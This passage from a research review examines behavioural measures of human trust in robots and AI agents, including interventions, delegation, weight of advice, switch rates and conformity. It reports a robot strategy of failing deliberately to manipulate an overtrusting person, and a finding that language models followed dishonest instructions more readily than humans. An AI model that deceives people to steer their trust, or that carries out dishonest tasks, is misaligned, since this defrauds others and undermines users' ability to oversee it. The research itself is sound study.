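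Chen and colleagues used such choices to build a robot that takes trust into account. Their 222 online participants answered four of Muir's questions about trust before the task and after each object. The researchers used the answers and choices to estimate how trust changes after a success, a failure or a takeover, and how likely a person with a given level of trust is to intervene. The robot can't observe trust, so it assigns a probability to each level and revises these probabilities as the person acts.

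The researchers tested the robot with 201 people in an online simulation and 20 people in the laboratory. It moved the bottles first and left the glass until it estimated that the person's trust was high enough. A comparison robot went straight for the glass, which was worth the most points. People intervened significantly less with the robot that took account of their trust. Growing trust can explain this result, although some participants may just have got used to not intervening while the robot moved the harmless bottles. A difference in total stakes can't explain it, because both robots had the same five objects to clear.

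A low intervention rate isn't always a good outcome. The robot in these comparisons never failed, so every intervention was unnecessary. But when Chen and colleagues considered a robot that was likely to drop the glass, its best strategy with an overly trusting person was to fail with a bottle on purpose, so that the person would step in before the glass broke. They assume that people don't expect the robot to deceive them and that trust depends only on its ability. A person who discovered the trick might think the robot more capable but less honest, and an intervention rate wouldn't separate these two judgements.

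Stakes can also change people's behaviour without changing their opinion of the robot. If the penalty for breaking the glass were 27 points instead of 9, the threshold would rise from 0.75 to 0.9, and a person who put the robot's chance of success at 0.8 would start to intervene.

In *Simulations and Self-Driving Cars*, Pedersen and colleagues (2018) divided 121 participants among six conditions in a driving simulator and told them that they could take control of the automated car at any point. Participants were significantly less trusting when the simulation had real-life consequences (*p* = .014). According to Law and Scheutz, the consequence was a small electric shock if the car crashed. Participants who believed they would be shocked took over more often and, when asked why, said they did not trust the car.

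Yet the car drove no worse in those conditions. In Mayer and colleagues' model of trust, the shock would increase the risk without changing trust, so more people would take over even though their opinion of the car was the same. The participants' own explanation suggests that their trust fell, but "I didn't trust it" is also a natural thing to say after acting cautiously. Asking people in every condition to estimate the chance of a crash would help settle this. If the estimates were equal, the shock changed what people were willing to risk rather than what they expected of the car. Either way, people in a simulator with no consequences are likely to look more trusting than they would be on the road.

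### Giving away the whole task

A delegation measure usually records one decision, made before the work begins. The participant chooses who will do a task from at least two options, such as themselves, a machine or another person. If there are several tasks, the delegation rate is the share of them given to the machine. Because the choice is always a comparison, a participant may give a task to a machine they trust little if the alternative is worse.

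Sanders and colleagues asked participants to act as supervisors choosing between a robot and a human. Participants picked the robot for a dangerous task and the human for a menial one, probably because they preferred to put a robot in harm's way, not because they thought robots less capable of menial work than of dangerous work. Law and Scheutz report that the participants also gave whichever agent they had chosen a higher score on the Trust in Automation Scale. The trust may have followed from the choice, however, since someone who has just picked a robot for a job has a reason to rate it highly.

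Rossi and colleagues used delegation to study how a robot's errors affect trust. They first asked people how severe various robot errors were, then showed participants a robot making errors of differing severity, followed by an emergency. Participants who had seen severe errors more often said they would not leave the emergency to the robot, while those who had seen small errors were more willing to handle it together with the robot. Including teamwork as an option is useful because people with moderate trust would otherwise have to choose between the robot and themselves. But the emergency was only a scenario, and expressing distrust in answer to a question about it is quite close to filling in a questionnaire.

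People may also delegate because a machine will do what they would rather not do themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave participants tasks in which they could earn more by cheating, such as reporting the result of a die roll, and had them instruct a machine to report for them. Participants asked for more cheating when they could set the machine a general goal, or train it on examples, than when they had to specify what it should do. This held whether delegation was voluntary or required. Large language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did.

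A person who hands over a task for this reason trusts the machine to earn the money, but is hardly counting on it to be honest. A researcher who saw only the delegation rate might mistake this choice for confidence that the machine is both honest and capable.

### When the two signs disagree

The Claude Code figures quoted earlier come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studies delegation and intervention outside the laboratory. As users gain experience, they go from using full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions to over 40 percent, and from interrupting 5 percent of turns to around 9 percent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. If automatic approval shows trust and interruption shows distrust, experienced users both trust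 and distrust the agent more than new users do.

Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they supervise. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and some simple arithmetic shows what it would require. Suppose that people interrupt a fraction *m* of turns in manually approved sessions and a fraction *a* in automatically approved ones, that experience changes nothing except the mix of sessions, and that both kinds of session have equally many turns. Then, in percent,

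0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5 for new users, and

0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9 for experienced users.

The solution is *m* = 1 and *a* = 21, so a change of approval mode could explain the whole increase only if people interrupted 21 times as often in automatically approved sessions. If experienced users approved everything automatically in half their sessions, the ratio would still be nearly 7. Such a gap is possible, because a user who can refuse a command at the prompt has little need to interrupt, but it is large enough to suggest that something else also changes with experience. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would test this directly, but Anthropic's post doesn't give them.

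Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Experienced users are probably also a somewhat self-selected group, since people who dislike the agent are unlikely to reach their 750th session. Many interruptions have little to do with distrust. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason and found that 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 percent came when the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, 7 percent came when the user had received enough help to carry on alone, 7 percent when the user wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5 percent when the user had changed their requirements.

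The evidence for closer monitoring is indirect. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment, but a turn without one could mean that they were satisfied with what they saw or weren't watching. If experienced users do watch more closely, this seems to conflict with the milk plant findings of Muir and Moray, and of John Lee, that operators monitored automation more when they trusted it less. Both could be true if users trust the agent not to run a harmful command but doubt that it has understood what they want, in which case approval and interruption are signs of trust in different things.

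The trend also depends on the group studied and the unit of counting. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That comparison follows a group over calendar time, as the product improved, and counts by session instead of by turn. Interruption rates may also depend on how often the agent asks questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Each question gives the user a chance to correct it without interrupting, so an agent that asks more may be interrupted less even if users trust it no more.

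A later experiment shows that a lack of intervention can be weak evidence of trust. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers may have been more careless than ordinary users because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. A researcher who treated approvals as trust would have recorded trust growing throughout the session, but it is more likely that people had stopped reading the prompts.

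### Separating trust from its rivals

Trust is one of several things that can affect whether a person intervenes or delegates a task to an agent. Researchers can separate its effect from the others only if they hold the other factors constant, measure them or vary them on purpose.

| Confound | How it changes behaviour when trust stays the same | Design that controls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | People who rate their own skill highly keep the task | Measure confidence before each choice, or offer two machines and no manual option |
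| Workload | Busy people leave the machine alone because they have no time to step in | Vary a second task at random while the machine's reliability stays fixed |
| Stakes | A costly failure makes people step in at a lower level of doubt | Fix the payoffs, or vary them and ask for the estimated chance of failure |
| Default settings | People keep the mode that they start in | Assign the starting mode at random, or make everyone choose |
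| Blame | People choose the option that will look better if things go wrong | Vary who has to answer for the result |

Experimenters who vary a task's difficulty should also ask participants how demanding it felt, because people don't always perceive a harder task as a heavier workload. In Patton's warehouse experiment, the harder version did not increase the use of automation, but it did not change people's self-confidence either. In the ship-detection task, which had four levels of difficulty, use differed between the easiest and the hardest. A third experiment found that perceived workload influenced people's use of automation. Task difficulty also makes it harder to infer trust in agents from how often people get involved in their work. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 percent of the actions that agents took on the simplest tasks through its programming interface, but in only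 67 percent on highly complex ones. Presumably this is because checking every step of a long job is impractical, not because people trust agents more with harder work.

Default settings affect trust between people too. *Trust and self-control: The moderating role of the default* reports two studies in which people with poor self-control tended to stay with whichever response took the least effort, so whether they appeared trusting depended on which response that was. Claude Code required manual approval by default when Anthropic collected its figures on experience, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users learning where the setting was. Now that many new sessions start without manual approval, the same measure would show a jump in trust even if nobody's opinion had changed. Switching away from a default is better evidence of how much a user trusts the agent than keeping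 it, because switching takes a decision.

Concern about blame can make people more or less likely to intervene. A driver may leave an automated car in control because a crash after taking over would be the driver's fault. In a hospital or a cockpit, people may step in because they could have to explain why they didn't. To test for this effect, an experimenter can keep the machine and the payoffs identical and tell half of the participants that they will have to justify the outcome to someone else. If this changes how often they intervene but not how reliable they think the machine is, some of what looked like trust or distrust was concern about who would be blamed for a failure.

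## Following advice as a sign of trust

A person who receives advice from an agent still makes the final decision, so researchers can measure how much the agent influenced that decision, not just whether the person delegated the task to it. Following advice can reflect both performance-based and relation-based trust. Someone who accepts a robot's restaurant recommendation has to believe that the robot knows the restaurants and that it isn't steering them towards a bad one.

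The standard procedure comes from research on human advisers, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor system. The participant answers a question alone, sees the agent's answer and then answers again. Of the 22 studies of reliance on AI advice that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected answers in this order. A few studies showed participants the advice from the start, so they had no first answer to compare with the final one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives another reason for collecting the first answer. Researchers can use it to work out how well the person could have done by combining their own judgement with the agent's in the best possible way, and then compare that with the actual result.

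The procedure also makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice, and some will then defend that answer. Someone who asks a chatbot before thinking about the question has no answer to defend, and may follow its advice more readily than they would in the laboratory.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

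Suppose a manager thinks a programming job will take 20 hours. An agent estimates 40, and the manager settles on 35. The manager has moved 15 of the 20 hours between the two estimates, so the advice has a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the agent, and 1 means the manager adopted its estimate.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
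| 20 | 40 | 35 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 20 | 40 | 44 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 40 | 16 | −0.2 |
| 20 | 21 | 23 | 3 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | Undefined |

A manager who overshoots to 44 may have taken the agent's figure as a hint that the job was bigger than it looked. One who retreats to 16 may distrust the agent or may have reconsidered the job independently. In the row with a weight of 3, the manager moved by only three hours, but the ratio is large because the advice was so close to the first answer. In the last row, the advice matched the first answer, so the formula divides by zero. The agent may have made this manager much more confident, but the weight of advice doesn't measure confidence, so some researchers also ask for a confidence rating before and after the advice.

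Researchers have to decide how to handle such cases. The six defined weights in the table average 0.96. Capping them at 0 and 1 lowers the average to 0.63, and dropping every value outside that range lowers it to 0.58. Two studies that treat overshooting differently can therefore report different levels of trust from the same answers.

A weight of 0.5 doesn't mean that someone half trusts the agent. If the person and the agent are equally accurate and make independent errors, taking the average is the best thing to do. More generally, if neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that gives the smallest expected squared error is

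*w* = *p*² / (*p*² + *a*²)

where *p* is the typical size (the standard deviation) of the person's errors and *a* is that of the agent's. Imagine two managers who both think the agent is typically off by 10 hours. An experienced manager whose own estimates are also off by 10 should give the advice a weight of 0.5. A new manager whose estimates are off by 20 should give it 0.8. As with the milk plant operators, the difference comes from their self-confidence and not from their opinion of the machine.

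### Agreement and switching

Many questions have only two answers, such as whether a review is fake. Here researchers count decisions instead of measuring distances. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the two simplest measures, which are

agreement rate = final decisions that match the advice / all decisions

switch rate = decisions changed to match the advice / decisions that first differed from it

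The agreement rate overstates trust because people often agree with an agent they have ignored. If a person and an agent each get 80 percent of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are independent, they will both be right 64 percent of the time and both wrong 4 percent of the time, so they will agree 68 percent of the time even if the person never looks at the advice. The rate would be higher on easy questions, where both are nearly always right. The switch rate avoids this problem by counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

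Neither rate depends on whether the advice was correct, so a person who accepts every wrong answer can score as highly as one who accepts only the right ones. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that account for this in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to correct advice when they were wrong at first. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong.

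In an invented set of 100 yes-or-no decisions, a person is right 70 times before seeing an agent's advice, and the agent is right 80 times.

| First answer | Advice | Decisions | Kept first answer | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The person ends up agreeing with the agent 89 times out of 100, which looks like near-total trust, but 70 of those agreements existed before the agent gave its answer. Of the 30 disagreements, the person switched on 19, a switch rate of 63 percent. The measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed are

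relative AI reliance = 15 / 20 = 75 percent

relative self-reliance = 6 / 10 = 60 percent

An older measure of over-reliance is how often the final answer is wrong when the advice is wrong. In the example, this happened in 14 of 20 cases, or 70 percent. But the person had already made ten of those mistakes alone, and the agent's advice led them to abandon a right answer only four times. Raees and Papangelis found that ten studies used the older approach, about as many as used the newer one.

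Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the agent together do better than either would alone. The person in the example narrowly meets this standard, with 81 right answers to the agent's 80.

The two measures are most useful together. A person who switches whenever the agent disagrees scores 100 percent on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, and a person who never switches scores the reverse. On yes-or-no questions, the two scores add up to about 100 percent for anyone who switches without regard to whether the advice is right. A higher sum suggests the person can tell good advice from bad. The person in the example accepted 75 percent of the useful corrections and rejected 60 percent of the harmful ones, for a sum of 135 percent.

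This sum changes how we can interpret the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and paid them 12 cents for each correct answer. After giving a first answer, everyone saw an AI system's advice, and half also saw the words in the review that had influenced the system most. The results below exclude one participant.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
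|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues conclude from the high self-reliance in the advice-only group that people could recognise wrong advice, but they may just have been reluctant to switch. The group switched to right advice 29.6 percent of the time and to wrong advice 28.1 percent of the time, so they hardly distinguished the two. With highlighted words the gap grew to about 8 points, which is better evidence that people could distinguish them to some extent, although the rise in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant (*p* = .05). The comparison is rough because the two percentages come from different reviews and people may hold right answers more firmly than wrong ones.

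The researchers also describe the low rate of switching to correct advice as severe under-reliance, which seems harsh. The system was 86 percent accurate in general, but they had chosen the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Caution therefore served the participants well enough, although they couldn't have learned this because they received no feedback during the main task.

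The highlighted words changed how people used the advice, but trust ratings hardly differed between the two groups. The explanation may have given people a reason to accept a particular answer without changing their view of the system. A researcher who measured only switching might have recorded a rise in trust that participants did not report.

Other kinds of explanation can simply make people more willing to switch to the AI's advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, meaning that people accepted more good advice but also more bad advice. Either measure alone would have been misleading, because the first made the explanations look helpful and the second made them look harmful.

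### Warnings and silence

An alarm, such as a smoke detector or a baggage scanner, gives advice both when it sounds and when it stays silent, as it usually does. People may follow one kind of advice but not the other. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), therefore distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the system warns, from reliance, which is doing nothing when it is silent. This meaning of reliance is much narrower than the general one of depending on an agent.

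*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measures both as percentages:

compliance = bags the screener rejects after a warning / all bags with a warning

reliance = bags the screener passes after silence / all bags without a warning

False alarms should reduce compliance, because they make a warning less likely to be true, and misses should reduce reliance, because they make silence less reassuring. Suppose that 10 bags in 1,000 contain a weapon, and that a scanner detects nine of them but also flags 51 harmless bags. Only 15 percent of its 60 warnings are true, but 99.9 percent of the 940 bags it doesn't flag contain no weapon. A screener who doubts most of the warnings but never searches an unflagged bag is responding sensibly to both. An average of the two percentages, or a single question about trust in the scanner, would hide the difference between these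 responses.

Real alarms often look like this because designers set the threshold low to avoid missing anything serious. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the result the "cry wolf" phenomenon. Operators who have seen many false alarms trust the system less and respond to its warnings more slowly and less often.

The evidence from driving is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which frequent false alarms made drivers comply less, and others in which compliance stayed about the same when the rate of false alarms changed. In one of its own experiments, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were reliable. People can also follow warnings they should ignore. In Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001),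 students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning light. They partly adjusted to the light's accuracy but kept responding to worthless warnings throughout, especially when the light was part of the display they were judging.

It is hard to say those students trusted a light that they had every chance to learn was useless. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* argues that compliance and reliance are valuable because researchers can define them purely as behaviour, without assuming that trust causes it. For example, a screener may reject every bag that triggers a warning because the rules require it, or because missing a weapon would be far worse than searching a harmless suitcase.

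### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on following a robot's directions. The researchers filled an office building with artificial smoke and tested whether people would follow a robot that had just made a mistake.

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a main experiment in which 26 people each followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For half of them the robot performed badly, going into the wrong room and circling twice before finding the right one. A hidden researcher was controlling it. The participants then filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed while smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red lights,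 pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through was in another direction and had exit signs.

All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it go wrong. Exploratory tests brought the total to 42 volunteers, most of them college students. In some of these tests, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. In others, it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture, but most people still did not leave by the way they had entered. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, a later paper by three members of the team (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018), reports that across all the tests, 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not.

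The result surprised the researchers because their online experiments had found the opposite. In those experiments, participants steered through an on-screen maze and chose whether to use a robot guide. When the researchers presented the maze as an emergency, a single failure by the robot halved the number of people who chose to follow it again, and reported trust fell by about as much.

The 13 people who followed the faulty robot are too few to show that nobody would refuse. Even if 20 percent of people would refuse, a group of 13 would include no refusals about one time in 18. But the sample is large enough to rule out a drop in following as steep as the one in the online experiments.

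These people may have followed the robot without trusting it. When asked afterwards, 81 percent indicated that following it meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that the participants inferred their trust from having followed the robot. If so, their answers don't independently support the behavioural measure.

Many participants had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost only at the robot. If they didn't realise there was another way out, they never chose the robot over an alternative. Others said they had seen and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger, so they may have had little to lose by following. *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, an article in The Christian Science Monitor, reports two more of the team's suggestions, that people were being polite or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Real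 emergencies also tend to make people passive and ready to accept instructions from anyone. Wagner and colleagues accept that it is debatable whether trust played any part.

*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* later repeated a robot evacuation in virtual reality, where the fire could not hurt anyone. Participants chose exits much as people had in a physical building, and reported similar trust. This may be because virtual reality is convincing, or because people in the physical building were not frightened either.

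The original design would be better with a group that saw an illuminated arrow, rather than a robot, pointing to the back exit. If that group had followed the arrow just as readily, the result would concern how people respond to directions in an alarm, not how they feel about robots. Making sure that everyone had noticed both exits would also help. The experiment is strong evidence that a robot's mistakes don't always stop people from following it, but much weaker evidence of overtrust.

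People sometimes do what a robot wants while openly doubting it. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot asked students to let it into a locked dormitory. Of the 15 participants who identified it as a possible bomb threat, 13 let it in. Social pressure can also lead people to go along with a group of robots.

A bonus for speed did not solve the problem. In another version of the online maze, participants received a base payment of about two dollars and could earn up to a dollar more by getting out quickly. After the robot had guided them badly, they reported less trust, but the number choosing to follow it fell by only 30 percent. According to their comments, those who no longer trusted the robot followed it because they still considered it better than no guide.

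### From algorithm aversion to language models

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecast better than a person. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described "algorithm appreciation" after finding that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

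The two findings are less contradictory than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants turned against the algorithm after seeing it err, while Logg's mostly received advice without learning how accurate it had been. The measures also differed, since Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between forecasters, which is closer to delegation, while Logg and colleagues used the weight of advice. Someone can move halfway towards an algorithm's estimate and still refuse to let it decide alone. Both groups worked with statistical forecasts, so their results are now more useful as history than as a guide to how people treat a chatbot that can argue for its answer.

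A newer experiment looked for the opposite of aversion, testing whether people trust an AI system more after seeing it get something right. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some conditions overlooked an invalid course. When an AI assistant was present, it helped catch the error, and every participant ended with a valid schedule. The mistake lowered trust in the human adviser, but correcting it did not significantly raise trust in the AI. The study measured ratings and intentions rather than whether people followed advice, but it suggests that an assistant supporting a human expert may gain little trust by being right.

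*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) examined the effect of having an AI system explain its advice in words. It scored participants on how often they followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice. Explanations raised this score by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 percent) than without (40.0 percent), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

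A score can rise even if people's judgement does not improve. Suppose an agent is right in 80 cases out of 100, and explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to follow it whatever it recommends. They will follow right advice in four more cases and wrong advice in one more, so the score rises by three points. Any persuasive explanation will look helpful by this measure if the agent is usually right.

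In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on the AI system were also more likely to follow its recommendation. The correlation was moderate (0.425), leaving about 82 percent of the variation in following unexplained. Reported reliance was also higher among participants who used the system's explanations more and lower among those who used the underlying evidence more.

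Distrust may lead people to check a system's evidence, or what they find there may cause the distrust. Either way, two participants may follow the same advice for different reasons. One takes the model's word for it, while the other reads the sources and finds that they support the same answer. The second participant would have reached that answer from the sources without the recommendation, so it would be a mistake to count the decision as trust in the model. The switch rate can't distinguish these cases, because both participants switched. To tell them apart, researchers need to record what participants looked at before they switched, or withhold the evidence from some of them.

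People now also ask language models about personal and moral problems, which may have no right answer to score the advice against. Without one, researchers can't calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance, though they can still count how often people switch. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) instead studies which AI adviser people choose when the advisers differ in their recommendations and in the values behind them. It cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice to leave a job may therefore have trusted its judgement, or may have already wanted to leave and not examined its reasoning closely.

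## Behavioural signs of relation-based trust

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job may also tell it what they think of their boss. They risk getting bad advice, and they also risk the company behind the chatbot passing their complaints on to the boss. Relation-based trust concerns the second kind of risk, which is betrayal rather than error. To observe this trust, researchers have to give people something that a machine, or whoever controls it, could misuse, and people have to believe that this might happen. Law and Scheutz found that very few experiments do this.

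Researchers can make a robot fail at its task, but they can't ethically test relation-based trust by letting it publish a participant's secrets. Participants presumably know this, and may feel safe because a university is running the experiment, whatever they think of the robot. Relation-based trust is also hard to measure separately from trust in the robot's competence, since a robot that leaks a password may have poor security rather than bad intentions.

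### Confiding in a machine

The most direct procedure is to ask people to reveal personal information. Law and Scheutz describe two 2018 studies by Behrens and colleagues that did this. In the first, participants saw a picture of a robot, heard it speak and marked on a list what information they would share with it. In the second, they met a robot in person, and the researchers asked them to tell it an embarrassing story about themselves and give it their login details for a website. Participants considered the robot with a male voice more trustworthy and were willing to tell it more.

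A person who tells the story risks ridicule, while one who gives away a password risks losing an account. Many people would refuse to give a password even to a close friend, and others would give it to anyone because the account contains nothing they care about. Some participants may answer because refusing seems rude, or because they are curious how the robot will react.

People may also confide in a robot because they don't regard it as a social agent, and so don't worry that it will think less of them. The students whom Pal and colleagues interviewed consulted AI partly because they were embarrassed to ask their teaching assistants. In that case, more disclosure would mean that people saw the robot as more of a machine, which is nearly the opposite of what the measure is supposed to show.

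Having the same people talk to several partners removes some of these problems. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) analyses recordings from three experiments in which participants answered personal questions from a human, a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker. In the largest, 61 people answered two questions from each partner, on topics such as relationships and mental health, which produced 366 recordings. Because each person talked to all three partners, the differences between partners don't depend on how open each person is in general. The researchers also scripted the machines' questions in advance to keep the interviews comparable. But they recorded every answer, so a participant who said more to the robot may have felt more comfortable with it, but can hardly have thought that it would keep the answer secret.

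Researchers must also decide how to score what people reveal. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of people who use chatbots for company, asks users how comfortable they are sharing personal matters and also grades their messages. A message counts as no disclosure if it doesn't mention the user, low disclosure if it mentions the user without sensitive content, and high disclosure if it contains personal, sensitive or emotionally vulnerable content. A long conversation about football therefore doesn't count as confiding. However, the grades don't measure how hard it was for the user to share something, because one person may closely guard a diagnosis that another mentions freely. A lonely user may also tell a chatbot things because there is nobody else to tell.

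In a stronger test, researchers could tell half the participants that the robot deletes each conversation and the other half that it may repeat what it hears to the next visitor. If both groups revealed the same amount, the participants probably didn't mind who found out, and their openness would be weak evidence of trust.

### Retaliation after a broken promise

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, had a robot break a promise and observed how people behaved afterwards. Each of the 82 participants played ten one-minute rounds of a tablet game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Both players shot asteroids for points, and sometimes one received a power-up that could either destroy every asteroid on the screen or freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Before the third round, Echo promised not to freeze the participant's spaceship, but then froze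 it during that round.

Echo froze every participant, but what it said varied. To about half of them it said "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!", which presented the freeze as a mistake. To the rest it said "Yes! You're immobilized!", which presented it as deliberate. After the round, Echo either apologised or denied having pushed the button. In the next round, the participant received a power-up and could freeze Echo in return. After the game, participants rated their trust in Echo from 1 to 7 on the eight statements of the Dyadic Trust Scale. The last rating in the table is derived from the paper's other averages.

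| What Echo said | Participants who froze Echo in the next round | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake, then apology | 14.3% | 3.54 |
| Mistake, then denial | 28.6% | 2.73 |
| Deliberate, then apology | 30.0% | 2.88 |
| Deliberate, then denial | 60.0% | about 3.2 |

Overall, 45 percent of people retaliated after the deliberate freeze and 21.4 percent after the apparent mistake. Only Echo's apparent intention differed, so this is good evidence that people distinguish betrayal from error even when a robot is responsible. However, the two groups no longer differed significantly by the second power-up, two rounds later.

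The group that retaliated most gave Echo the second-highest trust rating, although its rating did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. Across all participants, retaliation and trust ratings correlated at only −0.29, so they shared about 8 percent of their variation. Sebo and colleagues suggest that retaliation was an immediate, visceral response, while the questionnaire prompted reflection. Participants had also seen more of Echo by the time they answered the questionnaire, including a later round in which it received a power-up and did not freeze them.

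Retaliating against Echo by freezing it may be better evidence that someone trusted it before the third round than that they distrusted it afterwards. People who are angry about a broken promise usually believed it when it was made. Freezing Echo also did nothing to stop it from breaking its word again, so people may have done it out of revenge rather than distrust.

Some participants may also have frozen Echo just to win. Blasting asteroids earned participants about 90 points on average and freezing Echo about 58, but holding back an opponent can be worthwhile in a competitive game. Most participants said strategy influenced their choices, whichever choices they made. Others may have held back because of their own promises. Twenty people agreed that they had promised not to freeze Echo, and 18 of them never did, compared with about half of the others. They also rated Echo as more trustworthy.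 A group for whom Echo kept its promise would have shown how many people would have frozen it without provocation.

### Conforming to a group of robots

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length. People who answered alone were right 99 percent of the time. When people answered after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer, they agreed with the group 37 percent of the time. Researchers who repeated the experiment with groups of robots did not find this conformity. Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, suspected that people trusted the robots too little to follow them when they could see the robots were wrong, so they chose a task with no obvious answer.

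Each participant played a card game with three small snowman-shaped robots. All four players chose which of six whimsical drawings best fitted a word, such as "irony". Half of the 30 participants then saw how many players had chosen each card before they gave a final answer. In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots chose the same plausible card, which was never the participant's. Participants who could see the choices switched to the robots' card in 29 percent of these rounds, while those who could not did so in 6 percent. The lower figure is a useful baseline that a switch rate alone lacks, because it measures how often people change their minds without influence from the robots' answers.

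People may conform because they think the group knows better (informational conformity) or because they don't want to stand out (normative conformity). Most of the evidence from the card game points to informational conformity. Nobody switched in the round for the word "control", when every participant had picked a drawing of a hand holding a tornado. In answer to an open question, 69 percent of those who could see the robots' choices said they had switched because the robots were clever or because a group was more likely to be right. None mentioned peer pressure, although on a rating scale they reported feeling more pressure than the other participants did.

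People also took account of the robots' record, as we would expect if their trust was performance-based. Those who had switched to the robots' card and turned out to be right switched again in 55 percent of the following test rounds, compared with 29 percent for those who had switched and turned out to be wrong.

Other experiments have tested for normative conformity. *Children conform, adults resist* (2018) used Asch's line-judgement task and found that a group of robots swayed children but not adults. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022) argued in response, in *Adults still can't resist*, that a robot can put social pressure on adults when robots are a minority in a human group. In *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues ran a later version of the card game with 63 participants and found both informational and normative conformity. Schreuter,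 van der Putten and Lamers found that people conformed more often to an assistant with a human voice than to one that used text.

People can give in to a group they consider dishonest, so normative conformity is not trust either. In the card game, the clearest sign of relation-based judgement came from a participant who reported changing answers to go against the robots "because I was feeling manipulated". A conformity rate would not distinguish this person from those who simply preferred another card. To bring out such judgements, researchers could tell participants that the robots earn points whenever the participant is wrong. Following the robots would then require some faith in their honesty as well as in their judgement of the drawings.

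### The trust game

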